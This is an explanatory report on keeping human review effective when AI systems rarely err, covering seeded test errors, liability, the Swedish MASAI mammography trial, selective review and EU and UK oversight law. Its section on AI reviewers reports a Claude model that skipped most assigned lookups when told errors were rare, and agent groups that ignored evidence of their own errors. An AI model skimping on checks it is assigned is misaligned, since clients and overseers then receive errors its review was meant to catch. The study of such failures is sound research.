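A reviewer who recognises seeded errors can collect the bonus and ignore everything else. In the model, her effort on an output depends on how likely she thinks it is to be seeded. If she thinks an ordinary-looking output has a 1% chance of being seeded, rather than 5%, a bonus of 10 produces an effort of only 0.1 on it. If she can identify seeded errors perfectly, she makes no effort on the rest.

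Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected, because these look like the system's usual errors. But somebody had to find those mistakes, so they would leave out the kind of error that reviewers most often miss. Paying people to catch the familiar kinds might even draw attention away from the kind they miss.

The alternative is to alter a correct output. The accounts office could change £1,150 to £7,150, but £1,151 might be too small a change to matter, and £1,150,000 would be obvious.

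Seeded errors also take up review time. Suppose the insurer with 600 claims a day and eight reviewers adds 30 seeded claims. The reviewers then have 4.6 minutes for each claim instead of 4.8 and, if they are no more attentive than before, they miss 3.0 real errors a day instead of 2.8. The seeded claims are worthwhile only if the extra attention they produce outweighs this loss and the work of preparing them.

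The most serious danger of seeding errors to test reviewers is that one reaches real use. Seeding errors in 5% of 10,000 tasks creates 500, while a system with a 0.1% error rate makes about 10 real ones. A reviewer who catches half of both misses 250 seeded errors and five real ones. If the organisation then fails to remove one in 50 of the missed seeded errors, five more wrong results get through, which doubles the total. An office can hold a payment until it has removed the seeded errors, but a false aircraft on a live radar screen could distract a controller from a real one.

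### Duty and liability

People may also check carefully because they care about the consequences or could be held responsible for them. The model in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes a loss that the worker bears when a task fails. In the model, this loss encourages checking only in proportion to the AI's error rate, so liability also becomes a weaker motive as the system improves.

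However, liability is cheaper for the employer than a reward. In the model by Yin and colleagues, a fine of 500 for each missed error would produce an effort of 0.5 at an error rate of 0.1%. The reviewer would pay the fine only about once in 2,000 outputs, or 0.25 per output on average. A wage of 0.375 per output would cover both the expected fines and her effort. The assumption that payments cannot be negative matters so much because it rules out such fines.

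One fine would still equal her pay for more than 1,300 outputs, which many people could not afford. If her employer or an insurer paid it for her, she would lose much of her motive to check. And if only one missed error in ten were discovered, the fine would have to be 5,000 to have the same effect.

Because the manufacturer can also prevent errors, Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, divide liability between the manufacturer, who invests in the system's autonomy, and the operator, who must sometimes intervene.

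If a reviewer's sense of duty comes from wanting to protect customers, it gives her less reason to check as errors become rarer, just as with liability, because each check is less likely to prevent harm. But if she would feel bad about signing off something she had not read, that motive does not depend on the error rate. With this motive included, the model would predict some effort even with an almost perfect system.

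The Wharton summary advises managers that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That is plausible, but the effect of norms probably varies between professions and workplaces. Patrick Hall told American Banker that people are more likely to keep checking if they feel that the AI is helping with their own work and that they still make the important decision. Employers shouldn't assume that staff will have this motivation, since Holstein and colleagues cite research in which working with AI improved performance but could undermine intrinsic motivation.

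### Choosing a less reliable system

If better systems make people less attentive, a worse system might produce better results overall. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Guan and colleagues showing that the most accurate machine may not give the best joint performance. The formula *e* = *pR* shows when this could happen. In the table, the reward stays at 5 per correct result.

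| System's error rate | Reviewer's effort | System's errors in 10,000 outputs | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 500 | 375 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 100 | 95 |

Cutting the system's error rate from 20% to 10% makes the final results worse, but cutting it from 10% to 1% makes them much better, even though the reviewer almost stops checking. The perfect result in the first row depends on the assumption that full effort catches every error. If full effort caught only 80%, the reviewer would leave 720 errors with the 20% system and 680 with the 10% system, so the 20% system would no longer produce the better result.

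On Collins's figures, the better system alone would have been right 85% of the time, about ten percentage points more often than the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study who used it. Collins concludes that such a task does not need recruiters. A less reliable system is a particularly poor choice for a short-staffed office, because it keeps people attentive by giving them more errors to find and correct.

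The case for giving people some work without the system's help is stronger, because this preserves their skills. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models skills as improving when people deal with failures and fading when they rely on the system. The rarer the failures, the larger the share of cases people must handle without relying on the system to keep their skills. In the model, that share is more than nine in ten for radiology, which would remove most of the time saved. Seeded errors might provide some of the same practice, if people learn as much from them as from real failures.

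The Wharton summary recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose a system gets 1% of its outputs wrong, but all its errors fall in a known tenth of the outputs, where the error rate is 10%. The employer could pay 5 for each correct result in that tenth and nothing for the rest. The reviewer would still catch half of all errors, at an average cost of about 0.48 per output instead of nearly 50.

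## When can fewer people check without more failures getting through?

Breast screening in southern Sweden provides the strongest evidence that an organisation can cut checking by almost half without missing more failures. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could pick out the scans that need a second reader.

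*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial in which 105,934 women took part between April 2021 and December 2022. After each woman's scan, a computer assigned her at random to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to read the scan before switching the marks on.

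The radiologists made 109,692 readings in the control group and 61,248 in the AI group, or 44.2% fewer. They found 262 cancers in the control group (5.0 per 1,000 women) and 338 in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000), a rate ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). The number of women who were called back for tests but did not have cancer was almost the same, at 765 in the control group and 772 in the AI group.

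In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, an earlier report on the trial, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reader normally finds an additional 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, dropping most second readings without any other change would have left about 20 more cancers undetected in a group of this size. The trial reduced the number of readings and not the time for each, so it does not contradict the evidence that hurried reviewers miss more. However, nobody measured how long the readings took.

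### What interval cancers reveal

A screening programme can find more cancers without missing fewer. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour reports the scan as normal, and that day the report looks like any other normal result. If the tumour grows, a doctor may diagnose it before the woman's next screening. This is called an interval cancer, and the cancer registry records it whether or not anyone at the screening unit suspects a mistake. The researchers could therefore count failures that would have left no record in an accounts office.

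Some interval cancers could not have been caught at the earlier scan, because the tumour was invisible or did not yet exist. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), Lång, Hofvind and colleagues had two radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 429 women with interval cancers and sort them into clear scans, scans with faint signs, and scans with a cancer that readers had missed. According to studies cited in the earlier MASAI report, 20 to 30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous scan. Random assignment should make undetectable cancers about equally common in both groups, so a difference in interval cancer rates beyond chance would come from how the scans were read.

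In the final results, published in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of that interval, an 18% increase, is below the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept. This rules out a large increase but does not establish a decrease. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which gives the counts as 82 and 93, goes too far in announcing "fewer missed cancer cases".

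The trial also measures misses less precisely than its size suggests. An 18% increase would mean about 17 more interval cancers than the control group's 93. If 20 to 30% of those 93 were visible on the earlier scan, only 19 to 28 were clear misses. If the 17 extra cancers were all clear misses too, the number of clear misses would rise by 60 to 90%. An increase that large is unlikely, since the same radiologists found 76 more cancers with the software than without it, but the interval cancer counts alone don't rule it out.

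Gommers and colleagues also report sensitivity, the share of all cancers, found at screening or in the interval afterwards, that screening caught. It was 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Part of this gain may come from finding cancers earlier. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, so finding them early could still help the women.

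### Where a second reader helps

The software made the saving possible by picking out a small share of the scans that contained most of the cancers. The table uses Lång and colleagues' figures for the first 39,996 women in the AI group and leaves out 306 scans that the software failed to score.

| Risk score | Scans | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
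| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

A second reading of the 30,464 lowest-scoring scans would probably have added little. The 7% of scans that did get a second reading contained 85% of the cancers found.

The radiologists also rejected many of the software's warnings. They were told to recall every woman whose scan was among the riskiest 1%, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 39% of these women. This is reassuring after the experiment in which deliberately wrong suggestions, supposedly from an AI, misled radiologists reading mammograms. But the software in MASAI was usually a good guide, so the trial provides less evidence about how radiologists would cope if the software became unreliable.

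### Beyond one Swedish hospital

All 16 radiologists in MASAI worked at the same unit in Malmö. Fourteen had more than five years of experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read scans alone. They used one brand of scanner and one AI product, in a programme that recalls few women by international standards. A hospital that relies on new or temporary radiologists might not get the same result. Lång and colleagues also warn that evidence of safety could make radiologists rely too heavily on AI over time. The trial enrolled women over only 20 months, which may be too short to show this effect.

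Another large Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, compared reading methods on the same women's scans, which removes chance differences between groups of women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a research review, reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). AI as the only initial reader found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). But because two radiologists still read every scan, the study cannot show how many interval cancers would have followed if one of them had been absent.

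Results from outside randomised trials are similar. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's paper, cites a study in which the amount of reading fell by 34% and cancer detection rose by 17%. Without random assignment, other differences could explain part of that rise.

Mammograms are easier to sort by risk than many other tasks because a scan does not change while it waits for a reader. Managers at the Zurich control centre also matched staff to risk by letting one controller rest when air traffic was light, but the risk rose within minutes while that controller was out of calling distance. A low risk score justifies removing a reviewer only if the risk stays low until the work is finished or the reviewer can return in time.

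### Selective review step by step

MASAI reduced the number of readers per scan to one, but an organisation can also let low-risk cases through without any reader. The insurer with 600 claims a day could have its software score each claim for how likely the result is to be wrong, then set a threshold that fits its review capacity. With six reviewers present, it has 36 hours of review time a day, enough for 360 six-minute checks. It would therefore set the threshold at the score that about 360 claims a day exceed, have the reviewers check those, and let the other 240 through.

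Suppose the 360 riskiest claims contain 11 of the day's 12 errors, and a six-minute check catches 83% of errors as before.

| How six reviewers spend 36 hours | Errors missed per day |
|---|---|
| 360 claims chosen at random, 6 minutes each | 6.0 |
| All 600 claims, 3.6 minutes each | 4.1 |
| 360 riskiest claims, 6 minutes each | 2.8 |

With a good risk score, six reviewers miss no more errors than eight did when they checked every claim. But if the 360 riskiest claims contained fewer than about 9.5 of the 12 errors, the insurer would do better to give every claim a short check.

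The threshold should also depend on what a review costs. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, derive a break-even cost, which is the loss that reviews prevent divided by the number of reviews. In the example, reviewers catch 9.2 errors a day. At £500 each, that prevents a loss of about £4,600, or £12.75 per review. At the earlier rates of £1 and £3 a minute, a six-minute review costs £6 on a quiet day and £18 on a busy one. On a busy day the insurer should therefore send its reviewers fewer claims, with a higher average risk.

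### Errors made with confidence

Selective review misses errors in cases that the system scores as low risk. No reviewer sees these cases, so the errors don't appear in the reviewers' figures.

Failures can get through even when the system has a statistical guarantee. Singh and colleagues studied a technique called conformal prediction, which lists the plausible answers for each case. If the list contains exactly one answer, the case goes through automatically, and otherwise a person decides. The standard version can guarantee that the list includes the right answer in 90% of cases. But when one kind of case is rare, it can meet that target by including the right answer for 96% of the common cases and under 1% of the rare ones. If the rare cases are frauds, most of them could then pass as legitimate.

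Singh and colleagues found that setting a separate standard for each kind of case raised coverage of the rare kind by an average of 61.7 percentage points across 15 datasets. This helps with errors like those in the data used to set the standards, but it offers no guarantee against new kinds, such as errors from a faulty update.

A similar problem exists in mammography. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version of an AI system used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that readers had found at screening, but only 45.0% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. For the newer version, the figures were 93.5% and 44.5%. The upgrade therefore gave the top score to more of the cancers that readers were already finding, but not to more of the interval cancers.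 Some interval cancers were invisible on the scan, so no system could have flagged them all.

In MASAI, a radiologist still read the low-scoring scans. Leaving scans that scored 1 to 7 unread would have saved another 30,464 readings among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, but radiologists would have missed the six cancers in those scans. At 50 readings an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume, finding each cancer took about 100 hours of reading. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the radiologists could do with the time.

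The radiologists also had information that the software lacked. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, a quarter of recalls were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A score based on the image alone cannot reflect these symptoms, so a reviewer with separate information can catch errors that even a more accurate score would miss.

### A random sample of the unchecked cases

The insurer can estimate how many errors selective review lets through by checking a random sample of the claims below its threshold. If it checks 300 and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate among all the claims below the threshold is under about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 claims would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at higher rates the chance would be smaller.

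In general, after *n* checks without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If one of the 300 claims is wrong, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The insurer could check ten of these claims a day for 30 working days, which would take an hour a day. The sample has to be random, because reviewers who choose claims that look odd would learn little about those that look normal. The checking also has to be accurate. If reviewers would notice only half of the errors, a sample with no detected errors supports an upper limit of 2% on the error rate instead of 1%. If the software changes, the insurer has to start the sampling again.

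A 1% limit may be too high, because it allows up to 2.4 errors a day among 240 unchecked claims, while the insurer expects one. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) bases the sample size on how serious a failure is. In his example, an error that is present takes five minutes on average to find and ten minutes to repair, but ten hours to deal with if nobody finds it. Checking saves time overall only if more than about 0.85% of outputs are wrong. To show that the error rate is below this, reviewers would have to check 352 outputs without finding an error. If missed errors took ten times as long to deal with, reviewers would have to check about ten times as many outputs.

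Very rare failures require large samples to detect. Radiologists found about one cancer per 1,000 scans with scores of 1 to 9. If they had missed another one per 1,000, a second reading of 300 of these scans would probably have found nothing. Showing that they missed fewer than one per 1,000 would take about 3,000 second readings without a missed cancer, or 60 hours at 50 readings an hour. A large programme could manage that, and it is much faster than waiting two years for interval cancers to appear.

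### A second AI as the reviewer

If people are scarce, a second AI system could do the checking. Lijo tested this with short financial briefs that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up the companies' official filings one line at a time. It corrected all 25 planted errors when it had enough lookups to check all nine figures, and 32% when it had only one lookup.

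Like human reviewers, a model checked less when it expected errors to be rare, even though it does not get tired. Lijo told it that a lookup would take three minutes and that an error reaching the client would take up ten hours. On those figures, checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes and is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong. He then gave it drafts, 30% of which were wrong.

| What Lijo told the model about the drafts | Average lookups, out of 9 | Briefs with an error left in |
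|---|---|---|
| 30% are wrong | 9 | 0% |
| 3% are wrong | 1.9 | 22.5% |
| 3% are wrong, but treat this figure as unverified | 2.1 | 17.5% |

The warning hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the model labelled the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Checking nothing would have cost less if the figure had been true, so the failure came mainly from the information the model had. An organisation could avoid this by requiring the AI to check every line, which is more realistic for software than for a clerk with 150 invoices.

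The second AI can also be unnecessary. A cheaper Claude model wrote 140 briefs for the experiment without error. Having Sonnet review such briefs cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write them alone, and took 3.2 times as long. The experiment was small, covered one reviewing model and one kind of task, and came from an independent researcher who prepared the paper with Claude's help.

It also could not test what happens when both systems make the same mistake. Lijo's program inserted the errors, and the reviewing model had no particular reason to share them. In real use, two models that learned from similar data may misread the same sentence in the same way. If a share *s* of the first system's errors are ones that the reviewer also makes, and it misses a share *m* of the rest, the total share it misses is

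*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*

Suppose the insurer's software makes 12 errors a day and the second AI misses 20% of the errors it does not share. If the two systems share no errors, 2.4 errors a day get through. If they share a quarter, 4.8 get through. Adding a third system that shares the same errors would reduce this to about 3.4, but adding more such systems could never reduce it below 3, because they would all miss the 3 shared errors.

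Using a model from another company may reduce the errors the two models share, but it does not help if both are given the same misleading file. In Michigan, an AI reviewer given only the averaged incomes would have had no more evidence than a person would that they were wrong. The lookups in Lijo's experiment worked because the reviewer could compare the draft with an independent source, the official filings.

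AI agents do not always act on evidence of an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed attempts by groups of AI agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the attempt failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures exclude successful attempts, in which agents may have corrected many errors, and a language model did the classifying. Still, they suggest that a group of agents needs one assigned to look for contrary evidence, with the power to stop the others.

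### Conditions for removing a check

The Swedish researchers had good reason to trust the risk scores before they removed any readings. In earlier studies of past scans, the same version of the software had given the top score to 87 to 90% of the cancers found at screening. The researchers removed only the second reading of low-scoring scans and kept an experienced radiologist who could disagree with the software. Michigan and Australia, by contrast, removed the only person who might have questioned a result before it reached the claimant.

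The researchers also planned a safety analysis after 80,000 women and could have halted the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000, compared with a usual rate of about 5. This limit was generous because it allowed a fall of nearly 40%. They monitored the recall rate throughout, since a drop could have been an early sign that radiologists were overlooking cancers.

A hospital that adopts the method needs a similar arrangement. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have begun adopting it, and the study's leader, Kristina Lång, said that getting started is rather easy because it mainly means adding the software to existing computer systems. But she and her colleagues wrote in the earlier report that hospitals would also need a system for monitoring the software's performance. Monitoring takes staff time, which the hospital would have to set aside from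 the 44% it saves.

The trial does not show what happens if a hospital uses the whole reduction in reading work to leave vacancies unfilled. Each radiologist would then read as many scans as before, but most scans would have only one reader, with nobody else to catch what that person missed.

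## What does the law require of an organisation that relies on human oversight?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it sets no minimum time per case and, with one exception, no minimum number of reviewers. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit checks, education, migration and the pricing of life and health insurance. AI in products such as medical devices and lifts can also count as high-risk. Software that reads suppliers' invoices probably would not count as high-risk.

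The EU AI Act's oversight rules do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply to listed uses such as recruitment from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. National Law Review reports that the original date for the listed uses was 2 August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, even if the standards are late again.

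Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although a separate rule covers systems for public authorities. A private employer that keeps using an unchanged recruitment tool from 2026 could therefore stay outside the oversight rules after 2027.

An organisation cannot avoid the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer. In draft guidelines, the Commission wrote that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). This is because a reviewer does not change what the system is for, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*.

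### What the system has to make possible

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, who develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 14 mainly concerns how the provider designs the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the system to let reviewers understand its limits, monitor it, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it safely. If the rule covered the accounts office, a screen that hid the scanned invoice would be hard to defend.

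Reviewers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, because people can know about the bias and still follow wrong advice. The medical students in the prescribing experiment knew they should always check the software, but its faulty warnings still misled them.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility for automation bias as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers. The provider must make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer gets. A provider can put a warning on the screen but can't control how long the reviewer has to act on it.

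As an exception, the law sets a minimum number of people for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

Requiring two people does not guarantee more checking, because the rule does not require more hours. On the curve assumed for the insurance example, one reviewer with six minutes misses 17% of errors. Two independent reviewers with three minutes each miss 41% individually, so both miss 41% of 41%, or 17%. The second person may notice things the first tends to overlook, but most of the benefit comes from adding hours.

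A staffing rule also has to specify where people must be. The Zurich centre would have met a rule that counted names on the roster, even while one of its two controllers was resting.

### What the organisation has to provide

Article 26 addresses staffing more directly because it applies to deployers. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The article does not define support. It could include enough time and colleagues, but the next paragraph leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

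The provider could narrow that freedom through the instructions for use, which deployers must follow. If they limited a reviewer to 60 cases a day, an employer who assigned 150 would have difficulty claiming to comply. But a company that sells software to save labour has little commercial reason to write such a limit.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops that show a duty to check can achieve little when people lack the time to do it. The researchers asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that had graded student tests, and told them that university regulations required a person to do this. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had relevant expertise, but even with more training they could not have read a long answer properly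 in 15 seconds.

Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act defines. The article does not require them to keep enough staff to do the work manually in the meantime. The insurer with eight reviewers would have needed 34 people to handle its claims without software, so a short-staffed organisation has a strong incentive not to look for reasons to suspend its system.

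### When human involvement counts as meaningful

UK data-protection law has rules on automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a benefit, a loan or a job interview. Involving a human reviewer can take a decision outside these rules, which gives organisations a reason to appoint one who does very little. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) therefore treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement".

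These provisions took effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions, which the UK had inherited from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), to permission with safeguards. The ICO had already addressed what counts as meaningful human involvement in 2019, when the GDPR still applied directly in the UK. It warned that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with a system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. It also wanted reviewers to be confident that they could override the system without being penalised, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

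The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026) gives more detailed criteria. Before the decision takes effect, a person should review it, take the relevant data into account, and have the discretion and authority to change it. That person also needs training in the system's logic and limitations. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as review. Time is not among the criteria, but a reviewer needs long enough to read the relevant data. Reviews that average 1.2 seconds and are done without the patient's records, as at Cigna, would be very hard to reconcile with the criteria.

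The reviewer has to meet these criteria for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. When the insurer had only six reviewers, its best option was to check the 360 riskiest claims and leave the other 240 unchecked, but on the ICO's reading those 240 would be solely automated decisions. The reviewers could check every claim more briefly, but they would miss more errors.

The insurer can use the better method if it accepts that the 240 decisions are automated and applies the legal safeguards: informing customers, letting them respond or contest the decision, and providing human intervention. Stricter conditions apply if the decisions use sensitive information such as health data. If the 240 customers objected at the 5% rate Cigna expected for appeals, reviewers would have 12 extra cases a day. Reviewing these would take little time, but the safeguard depends on customers noticing errors,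 and few will object to an overpayment.

In *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), most employers described their recruitment tools as support for human decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were in practice making decisions alone. Managers facing many applications concentrated on high scorers and were unlikely to look at the rest. In the ICO's case study, a manager has been trained to review every candidate but only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

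One human approval may cover a long chain of decisions by a software agent. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects organisations to assess the whole workflow, because human input at one point is not necessarily meaningful. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) presents its criteria as a draft for consultation that will inform a later statutory code.

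The table compares what the rules require beyond a person's presence.

| Rule | Competence | Authority | Time per case | Number of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system must be understandable to reviewers | The system must allow overrides and stopping | Not specified | Two for remote biometric identification, with exceptions |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Required, with training | Required | Not specified, unless "support" includes it | Left to the organisation |
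| UK law, on the ICO's draft reading | Required, with training | Required, with discretion | Enough to consider the relevant data | Enough to review every decision |

### Whether these rules give false reassurance

US states such as Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are also introducing rules for AI in government, including duties of human review. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) warns that policymakers may assume that a person who is present is exercising judgement. Systems that save time can make officials more likely to defer to them. In his research, people came to rely more on assistance that gave them direct answers, and this made them worse at detecting even obvious errors later. An official may then remain formally responsible for a decision that the system has effectively made.

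If he is right, a duty of oversight could do harm by making a flawed system easier to approve. An agency that would never let software refuse benefits by itself might allow this if a caseworker had to sign each refusal. The caseworker would then take the blame for errors she had no realistic chance of finding.

This criticism applies most clearly to rules that require only a signature. Article 26 and the ICO's draft require more, and the ICO did not accept employers' claims that clicking "reject" made a decision human. In the Cigna case, a US court rejected the argument that it was enough for a medical director to push a button. Reviewers can also be useful, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County were, and even inattentive ones reduce the speed at which wrong decisions are issued.

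But requiring authority and training does not ensure that reviewers catch errors. Spatola would keep these requirements, but he also wants agencies to examine whether a task allows real scrutiny under time pressure, and to test whether people can still detect failures after using the system for a while. This would answer much of his objection if failing the test had consequences. In Michigan, staff who saw only averaged incomes would have failed however well trained they were, and the remedy would have been to change the system or stop using it. None of the rules in the table sets a detection rate below which an organisation must do either.

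### Records that could show oversight works

Some companies offer an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned human oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* lists this among the gaps in their documentation. A chart shows who the reviewers are but not how they work. A regulator could learn more from how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they override the system, how long their queue is and how many deliberately planted errors they catch.

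The law does not list these four records. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, but these may not show how long anyone looked at an output. In its draft, the ICO asks for a record of how a person was involved in the decision but does not specify what the record should contain.

The regulator can use time per case to show that proper checking was impossible, but not that it took place. Some students in the life-support experiment opened every reading and could not report what they had seen. Averages also hide uneven attention. A manager who spends ten minutes on each of 20 "green" candidates and five seconds on each of 180 "red" ones averages just over a minute per candidate, so the regulator would need separate times for each score.

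A low override rate may mean that the system is good or that the reviewer approves everything. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong and a reviewer catches half of them, without any wrong overrides. She would override about 1% of outputs, so a run of 300 cases with no overrides would be suspicious, because it has only about a 5% chance of happening. If only 0.1% of outputs were wrong, it would take about 6,000 cases without an override to be as suspicious. An employer that assesses 20 applicants a week has only 520 cases on file after six months. Setting a target for overrides would not help, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct outputs.

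A regulator who knows the length of the queue, how many hours reviewers have, how many claims arrive and how long a proper check takes can work out whether the checks fit into those hours. A short queue is not reassuring by itself, since reviewers can keep it short by checking less.

Seeded errors come closest to measuring what the law is meant to achieve, but small tests are imprecise. If reviewers catch 25 of 50 seeded errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Catching 100 of 200 narrows the range to 43% to 57%, but those 200 checks take 16 hours of reviewers' time at 4.8 minutes each. The insurer should also record how many reviewers were present for each test, because a good result with ten reviewers is weak evidence of how well they do when only six come in.
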